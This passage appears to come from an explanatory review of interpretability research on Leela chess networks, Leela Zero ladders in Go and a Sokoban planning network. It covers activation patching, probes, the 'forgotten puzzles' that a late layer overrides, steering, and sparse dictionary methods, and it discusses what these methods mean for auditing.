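| Loss in log odds | A move at 50% falls to | A move at 90% falls to |
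|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.50 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% |

In the knight puzzle, patching h6 does the most damage in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two boards differ at h6 and Leela computes the final score of the knight move partly from the activations at g6. But nothing in the architecture makes h4 important for a knight move to g6.

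The same pattern holds across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, patching the destination of the third move lowers the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowers them by an average of only 0.55.

These figures establish that the future square matters, but not why. For instance, a change on h6 could block a rook's path up the board from h4, so a network that only recorded how useful each square is for a rook in the current position might also depend on h4. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked at where the information on the future square goes and whether it identifies a particular move.

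### From the rook's square to the knight's

If h4 matters in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones, some attention head must carry information from one to the other. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that sets how much information each square takes from every other. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, and patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights is the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's.

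They tested this connection by ablation, which removes part of a computation instead of replacing it with values from another position. They set the single weight to zero and left everything else unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, a much larger drop than from setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. The effect is remarkable for one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. Many attention weights are already close to zero, so the ablation probably leaves the network in a state it could encounter normally. But the drop is smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, and L12H12 can't be the only route by which future moves influence the present one.

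To look ahead, a network must also work out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the network's 360 heads have weights resembling the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles whose solution runs beyond the third move, they took the heads for the piece making that move and blocked them from carrying information from its destination to any square except the one it came from. If a rook moved from d4 to h4, for example, the rook heads could carry information from h4 only to d4. The network could still represent the move itself but not its consequences. This lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

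The damage depends on whether the blocked heads match the piece that will stand on the square two moves later, which is harder to explain if Leela only recognises that the square is important. This doesn't rule out heuristics completely, because the same heads probably also register which squares a piece could reach on the current board.

### Reading the third move

To find out whether the activations identify the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It takes the destination of the first move, $t_1$, as given and scores every square $y$ as a possible destination of the third:

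$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1})$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of 768 activations at square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. In the knight puzzle, it starts from g6 and should pick h4.

On puzzles not used to train it, the probe predicts the right square with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reaches only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe can't be computing the third move by itself. A second probe of the same form predicts the square the piece comes from.

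The 92% accuracy applies to puzzles in which Leela strongly prefers the right moves and the opponent has little choice. An ordinary position with several reasonable continuations may have no single third move to predict.

### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves end on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the share was 47%. Jenner and colleagues found generally weaker effects in the 17% of puzzles where the two squares differ. In those puzzles, the result for L12H12 reversed, and its key weight mattered less than the other 4,095 together.

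Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied these differences systematically in the same network. Cruz labelled each puzzle by the order in which its moves use new destination squares. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the first two moves end on one square and the third on another. Patching the attention heads gave different results for each type of three-move puzzle:

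| Type | What happens | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | The opponent captures, and the player recaptures on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures that piece | None stands out |
| 123 | All three moves end on different squares | None stands out |

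L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, has a similar function in longer lines that don't. Jenner and colleagues had therefore found the most visible part of a more varied set of mechanisms. An auditor who monitored only L12H12 would miss most of any look-ahead the network does in 123 puzzles.

Cruz also extended the analysis to the player's third and fourth turns, which are the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the destination of the fifth move affects the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varies widely. The effect is large when the opponent's previous reply was a capture on the square the player had just moved to, and small when the fifth move captures the piece the opponent just moved. Cruz found the same ordering for the third move, and L12H12 can carry information directly from the fifth move's destination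 to the first move's. These results suggest that the network applies a general mechanism at different depths instead of learning a separate one for each.

The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its destination square has a small effect, and a probe predicts that square only slightly better than a probe on a network with random parameters. Leela therefore looks seven moves ahead only in a minimal sense.

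A player who looks ahead has to consider the opponent's reply, yet patching the destination square of the opponent's first or second reply (the second or fourth move) has no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle where that square is distinct. Probes can still identify both squares with high accuracy. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in their puzzles, which is plausible because they selected for replies that even the weak network predicted. Positions where the opponent faces a difficult choice would be a better test, but this selection removed many of them.

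### One line or several

To test whether Leela represents more than one continuation, Cruz looked for puzzles in which its preference is split between two first moves, each leading to its own predictable reply and third move. The first and third moves of the two lines had to end on four different squares. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

When Cruz patched the destination of the third move in one of the two lines, the network often became more likely to play the first move of the other. L12H12 seemed to handle the lines separately, carrying information from each line's third move to its first with little exchange between the lines. The published results for each puzzle type are based on 36 to 111 puzzles.

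This is reasonable evidence that Leela represents future moves from two lines in the same pass. It is less clear whether Leela compares them. Its final step converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering the score of B's first move automatically raises the probability of A's. That conversion may be the only comparison. To demonstrate search in the stricter sense, researchers would have to find a value for each line and show that Leela uses those values to choose between them.

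### Puzzles selected for success

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, because they would not know which line to look for when the network fails to solve a puzzle. This leaves open whether the mechanism also operates when Leela gets the answer wrong.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its intermediate layers ranks the solution first. The destination of the third move again has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the key weight in L12H12 again lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, even though that move starts with a lower probability. A probe predicts the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles in the same study. Part of that gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a randomly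 initialised network also do worse on them.

So the effects can occur even when Leela's final move is wrong. The test still used selected puzzles, however. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same filters for difficulty and forced replies, and they kept only puzzles where Leela found the rest of the solution once the first move was played. Puzzles that no layer solves remain unexamined, as do quiet positions, which make up much of a normal game and often have no forced line. Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim look-ahead in every position.

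Cruz concedes that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. A sacrifice on g6 followed by mate on h4 resembles many other attacks on a castled king. A network could have learned the whole sequence as one pattern, and h4 would then be important and readable without any step-by-step calculation. The mechanisms that recur at different depths are evidence against the network relying on a long list of memorised sequences. But they are compatible with the network chaining short patterns together, in which case look-ahead and pattern matching are no longer clearly distinct.

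A better test would use positions that break familiar patterns while keeping the tactics sound, such as unusual piece placements. If the third move's destination still mattered in those positions, memorised sequences would be a much less likely explanation.

### Ladders in Go

The ladder, a tactic in Go, seems to require look-ahead. The attacker threatens to capture a group of stones, the defender extends the group to escape, and the attacker threatens it again. The stones form a staircase across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. A defending stone on the path, called a ladder breaker, can let the group escape. Beginners learn to follow the staircase in their heads before starting a ladder.

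In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du examined how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, judges ladders. Its convolutional network has 40 layers of 256 channels, and each channel holds one activation for every point on the 19 × 19 board. Du built 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The typical probability the network gave to the move that continues the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

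Du then patched activations from the positions with a breaker into the positions without one, and measured how much of the change in log probability this reproduced:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

Replacing channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, which by the formula lowers the typical probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Channel 118's 1,805 values in those layers therefore carry most of the network's evaluation of whether the ladder works, although many later components help turn that evaluation into a move.

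In this network, information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction. In one test position, information from the breaker takes at least four layers to reach the ladder, and channel 118 reflects the breaker about as early as that limit allows. Du concluded that Leela Zero probably reads ladders with simple heuristics rather than internal search. The channel also looks almost the same when one of the attacker's stones is moved so that there is no ladder. It seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, while other parts of the network determine whether that stone matters.

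Du also noticed channels whose activations looked as if they were playing out the ladder, but patching them didn't change the move. Someone who relied on pictures or probes alone would have reported look-ahead that the network didn't use, so the interventions on Leela are stronger evidence than the 92% probe accuracy.

The conclusion about heuristics is still tentative. Du studied artificial ladders running in one direction and could only partly explain how channel 118 forms. The early timing doesn't rule out a primitive simulation either, since a convolutional network could extend the ladder a little in each layer. The ladder result does show that a network needn't imagine future moves to solve a task that people solve that way.

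### Skill and depth

If look-ahead takes several steps of computation, a stronger player might use the later layers more. That could explain Litman's finding that MAIA-3 uses deeper attention heads at higher rating settings, but the details of that finding give the explanation little support.

Litman's average depth weights each layer by the effect of removing its heads. With $m_\ell$ as the total change in a move's score for layer $\ell$, it is

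$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

The average depth can rise even when early heads keep the same effect. To use invented numbers, if heads in layer 2 contribute 3 units and heads in layer 6 contribute 1, the average depth is 3. If layer 6's contribution then grows to 3 units, the average rises to 4. Litman found roughly this pattern for knight forks of the king and queen. As the rating setting rose, one head in layer 2 kept a nearly constant effect, while two deeper heads grew four- to eightfold and reached 30% of the total. One of the deeper heads connects valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them, much like the knight heads in Leela.

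Longer calculations should then shift more than short ones, but they don't. For several kinds of puzzle, Litman compared the solution with the network's best other move in the same position. The solution shifted an additional 0.15 of a layer for checkmate in one turn, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices, which dominate the puzzles used on Leela, the additional shift was indistinguishable from zero. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper, blunders even as they became less likely.

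At higher skill settings, the network therefore seems to process the current board in a more specialised way, at least for forks. Litman cites research in which human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise, but the parallel is loose. MAIA-3 learned to predict human moves, and none of these measurements shows that it represents future moves.

### Planning in a smaller network

Researchers have described internal planning much more fully in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, which plays the puzzle Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network has only 1.29 million parameters. It applies three convolutional layers three times before each action and keeps its activations from one action to the next. It learned by trial and error, without being given a model of how the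 game works.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count this as planning only if the network forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions trace routes from boxes to targets. They watched these routes develop and found cases in which the network dropped an obvious but blocked route for a longer one that worked. They could also steer the player by changing the activations that represented the plan.

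Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they gave the network six extra rounds of computation before its first action, its success rate rose by 4.7%, and its plans became longer and more accurate. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because they found no value attached to competing plans.

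A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained how the network forms its plan. Many channels each represent a direction, and a high activation at a square means a box there will move that way. The network starts short path segments at the boxes and the targets, and its convolutions extend them square by square from both ends. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase the part that leads nowhere. When two routes compete, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

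The researchers tested each part of this account. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying paths. Erasing these channels' memory between steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Removing the connections through which competing directions suppress each other left two equally good routes active at once. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 levels, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers made the convolutions that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. Four separately trained networks had the same main components. The account is incomplete, and 21 channels have no clear interpretation.

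This level of detail helps auditors detect unintended aims, which is the hardest part of an audit. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's path activations do not represent a route's length, even though training penalised the network for every step. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route's segments connect sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The discrepancy with the training penalty is harmless, but the network's ordinary behaviour would hardly have revealed it. The researchers found it by understanding how the network chooses.

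Nobody has described Leela's look-ahead in as much detail as the Sokoban network's. Leela has about 85 times as many parameters, and chess adds an opponent whose replies matter. A Sokoban route also has a square on the board for each step, whereas several moves in a chess line can use the same square, as when a knight moves to g6 and a pawn captures it there. Researchers know some of the squares and heads involved, but not how Leela selects a continuation to represent, accounts for the reply or evaluates the outcome. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) follows the computation through components smaller than heads. An auditor can often read the next turn Leela represents in a forced puzzle, but can't derive from the mechanism which continuations it will miss. Even when Leela represents the correct continuation, it can play the wrong move, because the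 last layers sometimes override that continuation.

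## Correct solutions the network computes but does not play

In thousands of puzzles, Leela ranks the winning move first partway through the network and then plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues describe these "forgotten puzzles" in the November 2026 version of a study they first posted in August 2025. To find the puzzles, they had to read a move ranking from layers that normally produce none.

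### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced a method for this, the logit lens, for language models in 2020. It passes the activations after a chosen layer straight to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. This shows roughly what the network would answer if it stopped at that layer. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so the output stage can often decode the total before it is complete.

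Leela's design makes the skipping harder. Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. After each step, the network normalises the running total, which means that it rescales the activations on each square to a standard average and spread:

$$h' = N(a\,h + A(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = N(a\,h' + F(h'))$$

Here $h$ is the running total, $A$ and $F$ are the results of the two steps, $a$ is a constant of about 2.34, and $N$ is the normalisation. Modern language models usually normalise only the copy that enters each step and leave the total itself unscaled. In Leela, jumping from layer 5 to the output stage would skip 18 rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set $A$ and $F$ to zero in all the later layers but kept the rescalings. They also removed the constants that each normalisation adds, which changes the share of puzzles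 solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

Other versions of the lens train a small converter for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. That training would penalise the disagreements with the final output that define a forgotten puzzle, so a lens that needs no training is better here.

The move rankings the lens produces are good enough to play chess with. In a tournament among the layers, which are numbered 0 to 14, the policy read from layer 5 has a rating of 993. Layer 11 reaches 1117, layer 13 reaches 1670 and the full network reaches 2268. Until about layer 12, a layer's ordering of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ordering, so the late layers reorder the moves instead of just raising the probability of those already ranked highest. A layer may also hold information that the output stage can't yet read, which the lens would miss.

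### A mate in two, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver checkmate on the next turn. Every other legal move leaves Black at least 4.3 pawns behind, according to Stockfish. The table gives the percentage probability of four of Black's moves at different depths:

| Depth | Queen takes f1 (correct) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
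|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Layer 0 | 45.7 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 23.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Final output | 5.8 | 0.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 |

The correct move, a queen capture, is the most probable move from layer 0 through layer 13, but its early lead probably has nothing to do with the checkmate. At layer 0, it and three other queen captures share 98% of the probability, which suggests a simple preference for captures. Layer 12 is better evidence that the network has computed the checkmate, because the correct capture rises to 88.3% while the other three fall to almost zero. At layer 14, three losing quiet moves by the queen and a rook hold three quarters of the probability.

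The definition covers both large drops and near-ties. In one puzzle, a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% at layer 10 to 12% at the end, and the two moves that overtake it lead to roughly equal positions. In another, a queen sacrifice that forces mate ends at 35.99%, just behind a pawn move at 36.12%.

### How often it happens

Sandmann and colleagues applied the selection criteria of the look-ahead tests and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves. Leela solves 88.6% of a separate sample of 10,000 puzzles chosen without those criteria. The study's percentages imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures in that sample are forgotten puzzles and that no layer solves the rest.

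Of the 8,648 puzzles in the set, 87.3% have solutions that involve a sacrifice, meaning the player falls behind the starting material balance at some point in the line. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution. The selection criteria favour sacrifices, so the general sample gives a fairer comparison. In that sample, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

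In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gives a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela plays. This comparison requires running the network again on the position after each move, so it does not show that the value head contradicts Leela's move choice within a single run. On the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average winning probability of only 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the correct move.

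The low first figure is consistent with the policy. The value head learns from the results of self-play, so its estimate for a position should be close to the average over the moves the program is likely to play:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

Here $\pi(m)$ is the policy's probability for move $m$, and $V(s_m)$ is the estimate after that move, from the same player's point of view. For the winning probability, the right-hand side averages 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The value head therefore evaluates the position as if the player will probably miss the win. An auditor who looked only at that evaluation would get no warning of the error, but could find most of these errors with little computation by evaluating the position after every legal move.

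### Whether look-ahead finds the solution

The correct move could rank first at an intermediate layer by luck, as it seems to at layer 0 in the mate in two. But the look-ahead tests of Jenner and colleagues give similar patterns on forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Sandmann and colleagues count look-ahead as present if patching the third move's destination square does more damage than 95% of patches to a random square. By this measure, it is present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching.

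They then tested whether the intermediate solution depends on this look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead is present and the solution still ranks first at layer 13. Zeroing the weight in head L12H12 that links the third move's destination to the first's makes the solution lose first place at that layer in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when the head's other 4,095 weights are zeroed. Another head, L13H3, partly duplicates the connection, and cutting the link in both heads raises the share to 44.4%. In a control that cuts each head's strongest other connection instead, the share is 7.5%.

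These shares are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. But in more than half of the puzzles the solution remains after both cuts, so it may not always depend on look-ahead. The evidence that look-ahead works normally is good for the set as a whole but weaker for any single puzzle.

The override is easier to locate. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution still holds after the last layer's attention step, so only that layer's feed-forward step can displace it.

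### A late shift toward safe moves

Leela tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, which led Sandmann and colleagues to suspect a learned preference for safety. Such a preference would usually be sensible, since most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes. To measure it, they gave each layer a concept preference, the average change that its moves make to a Stockfish 8 score:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

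Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $c(s)$ and $c(s_m)$ are the concept's scores before and after the move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sacrifice lowers the player's own king safety by 40 points, a king move raises it by 20 and a capture leaves it unchanged. A layer that gives these moves probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30% has a concept preference of −22, and a layer that gives them 10%, 80% and 10% has a preference of +12.

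Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This trend alone doesn't establish a bias toward safety, because the policy also gains more than 1,100 rating points between layer 11 and the output, and stronger players leave fewer pieces open to attack. The measure also considers only the position right after the move, so even a winning sacrifice can appear unsafe.

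### Steering against safety

To test the explanation causally, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network, which means that they added a fixed vector to its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

The unit vector $v$ points in the direction where a small change most increases the final policy's preference for a concept. It was computed from ordinary engine games, without any puzzles. The layer's activations have average length $\bar{n}$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. The intervention adds the same vector on all 64 squares.

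The best setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with $\alpha = -0.5$. When the strength was chosen on half of the 10,000 general puzzles and tested on the other half, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4% on average. Random directions helped much less. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that also appear in the general sample.

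In the general sample, steering led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 it had previously solved. Sacrifices work less often in ordinary games than in puzzles, so steering could do more harm there. The network that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzles alone became weaker in full games.

About 240 of the 519 gains are puzzles that no layer had solved, or 34.4% of all such puzzles. This complicates the claim that steering only uncovers solutions the network has already found. The lens may have missed some of those solutions, but a push toward forceful moves could also produce correct answers by itself, since puzzles usually have forceful solutions and a position offers only a few forceful moves. The push is also large, at half the average length of the activations, so it may do more than weaken one preference.

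Because 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the safety concepts are only proxies for these types of move. Concepts that identify such moves well tend to steer better. Three of the four safety concepts still steer considerably better than this relationship predicts, while the fourth, the player's own king safety, steers only slightly better than predicted.

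Steering at layer 2 supports the idea of a late override more directly. Increasing the weight that layer 2 gives to the weakness of the opponent's king recovers 240 forgotten puzzles in the general sample. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability stays close to its usual values through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appears only in the final layer. The steering therefore seems to work mostly by weakening the override. Overall, the experiments point to a preference for safe play as a likely cause of much of the forgetting, but Stockfish's formulas are only proxies for whatever the network computes.

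### The training target and added search

Leela's policy learned to imitate search, so the final layer might favor quiet moves in these positions because the search did too. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data. The resulting target gives the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average and ranks it first in 99.4% of puzzles.

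The search succeeds because its training settings make it try every legal move at least once, even if the policy gives the move a very low probability. After the correct move, the value head usually recognises the win, and further visits follow. Training penalises the difference between this target, $t$, and the policy with the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_m t(m)\,\ln \pi(m)$$

On forgotten puzzles, the average penalty is 2.22 for the final output and 1.72 for the policy read from layer 13. On solved puzzles, it is 0.52 for the final output and 1.03 for layer 13. The last layer therefore improves the policy on solved puzzles and worsens it on forgotten ones, as expected from a rule that is right on average. The network is wrong on the forgotten puzzles by the standard of its own training, although it probably never saw these positions in training. The search in this check also used the fully trained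 network, and a version from earlier in training might have found fewer of the solutions.

In normal play, search repairs most of the damage. The table shows how often the full program plays the correct first move, depending on how many positions it may search:

| Positions searched | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, normal policy | Solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
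| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

The 0% and 100% in the first row follow from how the researchers chose the puzzles. When it searches eight positions, the program already finds more than half of the forgotten solutions, but the last layer increases the number of positions it must search to find them. The normal policy fails to find 71 of the 8,648 at any search size tested, compared with 38 for the layer 13 policy.

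### Consequences for audits

In the forgotten puzzles, Leela doesn't play the mate in two, even where its look-ahead mechanism is active and affects the probability of the correct move. An auditor who had confirmed that Leela looks ahead might reasonably have predicted that it would play the mate. Finding a mechanism doesn't establish that it determines the output. The auditor also has to know what else contributes and which contribution has the larger effect when they conflict.

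A wrong answer doesn't establish that a network lacks the ability, as Maia-2's blunders already suggested. Leela's network alone would score zero on the 8,648 puzzles, but a little search or one added vector recovers most of the solutions. The two cases differ, because Maia-2's rating input called for weak play, while Leela's training always rewarded the best move that search could find. A failed test for a dangerous ability therefore gives an auditor limited reassurance if users can add search or alter the activations. Steering also needs controls, because it can produce correct answers that no layer had ranked first.

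Sandmann and colleagues note that late layers in some language models override a correct answer because of false examples or a tendency to agree with the user. They suggest that such overrides may be more visible in models that run without search, because nothing corrects the output afterwards. Their own experiments can't show how widely the chess result applies, because they ran the causal tests on only one network. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but all of these networks share the same general design.

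They also don't explain how the last feed-forward step carries out the override or which features of a position trigger it. Without that explanation, an auditor can recognise a forgotten puzzle by comparing the layers but can't predict which mates Leela will miss. Predicting them would require analysing parts smaller than layers and heads. This kind of analysis has traced one missed mate to a pawn on g2.

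## Breaking the whole network into readable parts

Below the level of layers and heads, a network consists of neurons, the individual numbers inside each step. Neurons are hard to use in an explanation because a single one may respond to a pin in one position, an open file in another and a castled king in a third. Researchers therefore try to split the activations into features that each respond to one thing. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (April 2026) did this for every layer of a Leela network and used the features to explain individual moves.

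### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. A layer with 1,024 numbers per square can represent only 1,024 concepts if it reserves one number for each. It can represent many more if each concept has its own direction in activation space and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

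Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent a pin, a fork and a passed pawn. It could space the three directions evenly around a circle:

$$\text{pin} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{fork} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{passed pawn} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it doesn't detect any one of them. But if the position contains only a fork, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), and taking their dot product with each direction gives −0.5 for the pin, 1 for the fork and −0.5 for the passed pawn. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the fork. If a pin and a fork occur together, both values drop to 0.5 because their directions overlap.

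A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find such directions without being told the concepts. It approximates a list of activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. The set of directions is called a dictionary and usually has many more entries than $x$ has numbers. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most features at zero for any one input. Afterwards, people look at the positions where a feature is most active and try to work out what those positions have in common.

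A linear probe, by contrast, starts from a concept someone has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that each method suits a different job. In work they review, classifiers built on SAE features did not beat those built on the original activations in 113 text classification tasks. SAEs are better at proposing concepts the researcher hadn't thought of, which is what an auditor needs when looking for a flaw nobody suspects. But a concept the researcher hadn't thought of can still be familiar once someone points it out.

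### Earlier dictionaries for board games

Researchers can check a dictionary learned from a board-game model against facts about the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* for a small language model trained only on the move lists of 16 million human chess games. It was never given the board positions, yet it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

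They compared the SAE features with 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Precision is the share of a feature's activations for which the fact is true. Recall is the share of cases in which the fact is true that also activate the feature. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For each fact, they took the highest F1 score of any feature, then averaged these scores across all the facts. They call this average "coverage", but it measures how well the features match a human list of facts, not how much of the network's computation the features explain. They also tried to reconstruct the whole board from features that each had a precision of at least 95%.

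| Method | Average best match | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random parameters | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between the first two rows is good evidence that the features reflect something the network learned. The last row shows that the dictionary missed information that was there. Several features together reconstruct the board much better than single features match single facts, so the SAE probably split many facts into narrower cases.

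Another option is to build a network whose own neurons are readable. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained similar chess models with wider layers. The neurons of one model scored 0.53 on the same matching measure, compared with 0.45 for an SAE on a narrower model. This approach helps people designing a new network, but not an auditor examining a finished one.

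*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applies dictionaries to Leela. The method compares positions from good and bad continuations and separates the features they share from those that differ. The paper shows hand-picked features that seem to respond to protected pieces and rook threats. The dictionary as a whole was less convincing, with 153 features that were almost never active and 177 that were active more than 10% of the time. A classifier that used the features to tell good continuations from bad ones reached an F1 score of only 0.58.

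Monroe and colleagues decomposed two middle layers of an early version of MAIA-3 and annotated the first 20 features in each layer, out of 8,192 in total. The order of the features is arbitrary, so the sample was not hand-picked. Many have precise descriptions, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop. At least six of the 40 are marked "not interpretable", and a few others have descriptions that join unrelated things, such as a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn. The share of unreadable features is probably higher in the network as a whole, because the researchers chose these two layers partly for being the most interpretable. MAIA-3 also learned from human games, so it is less likely than Leela to contain anything unfamiliar.

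### Replacing each step of Leela's network

Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers, 1,024 activations per square and 32 attention heads per layer. Without search, it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

They trained a transcoder for each feed-forward step. An SAE reconstructs activations at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder takes the input of a step and predicts its output:

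$$z = \text{TopK}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

For each square, $W_E$ turns the 1,024 inputs into 16,384 feature scores. TopK keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining feature then adds its own direction, a column of $W_D$, to the predicted output $\hat{y}$. The result is a sum of 30 contributions that people can inspect one by one.

Attention is harder to decompose because it moves information between squares, and one head may do several unrelated jobs. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces the 32 heads of a layer with 16,384 much narrower ones, of which only a few are active on any square. Each carries a single number from square to square:

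$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_V\cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = z_i\,w_O$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much square $i$ takes from square $j$, and $d$ is a scaling constant. The product $w_V\cdot x_j$ is the number read from square $j$, and $w_O$ is the direction in which the feature writes its result. The full output on a square is the sum of what the active features write there. Because $z_i$ is a sum over squares, researchers can see how much each square contributes to an activation. If a feature is active on h7 and nearly all of its value comes from a bishop on d3, it may represent the bishop's control of h7.

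With 16,384 features for each of the 30 steps, the full dictionary has 491,520.

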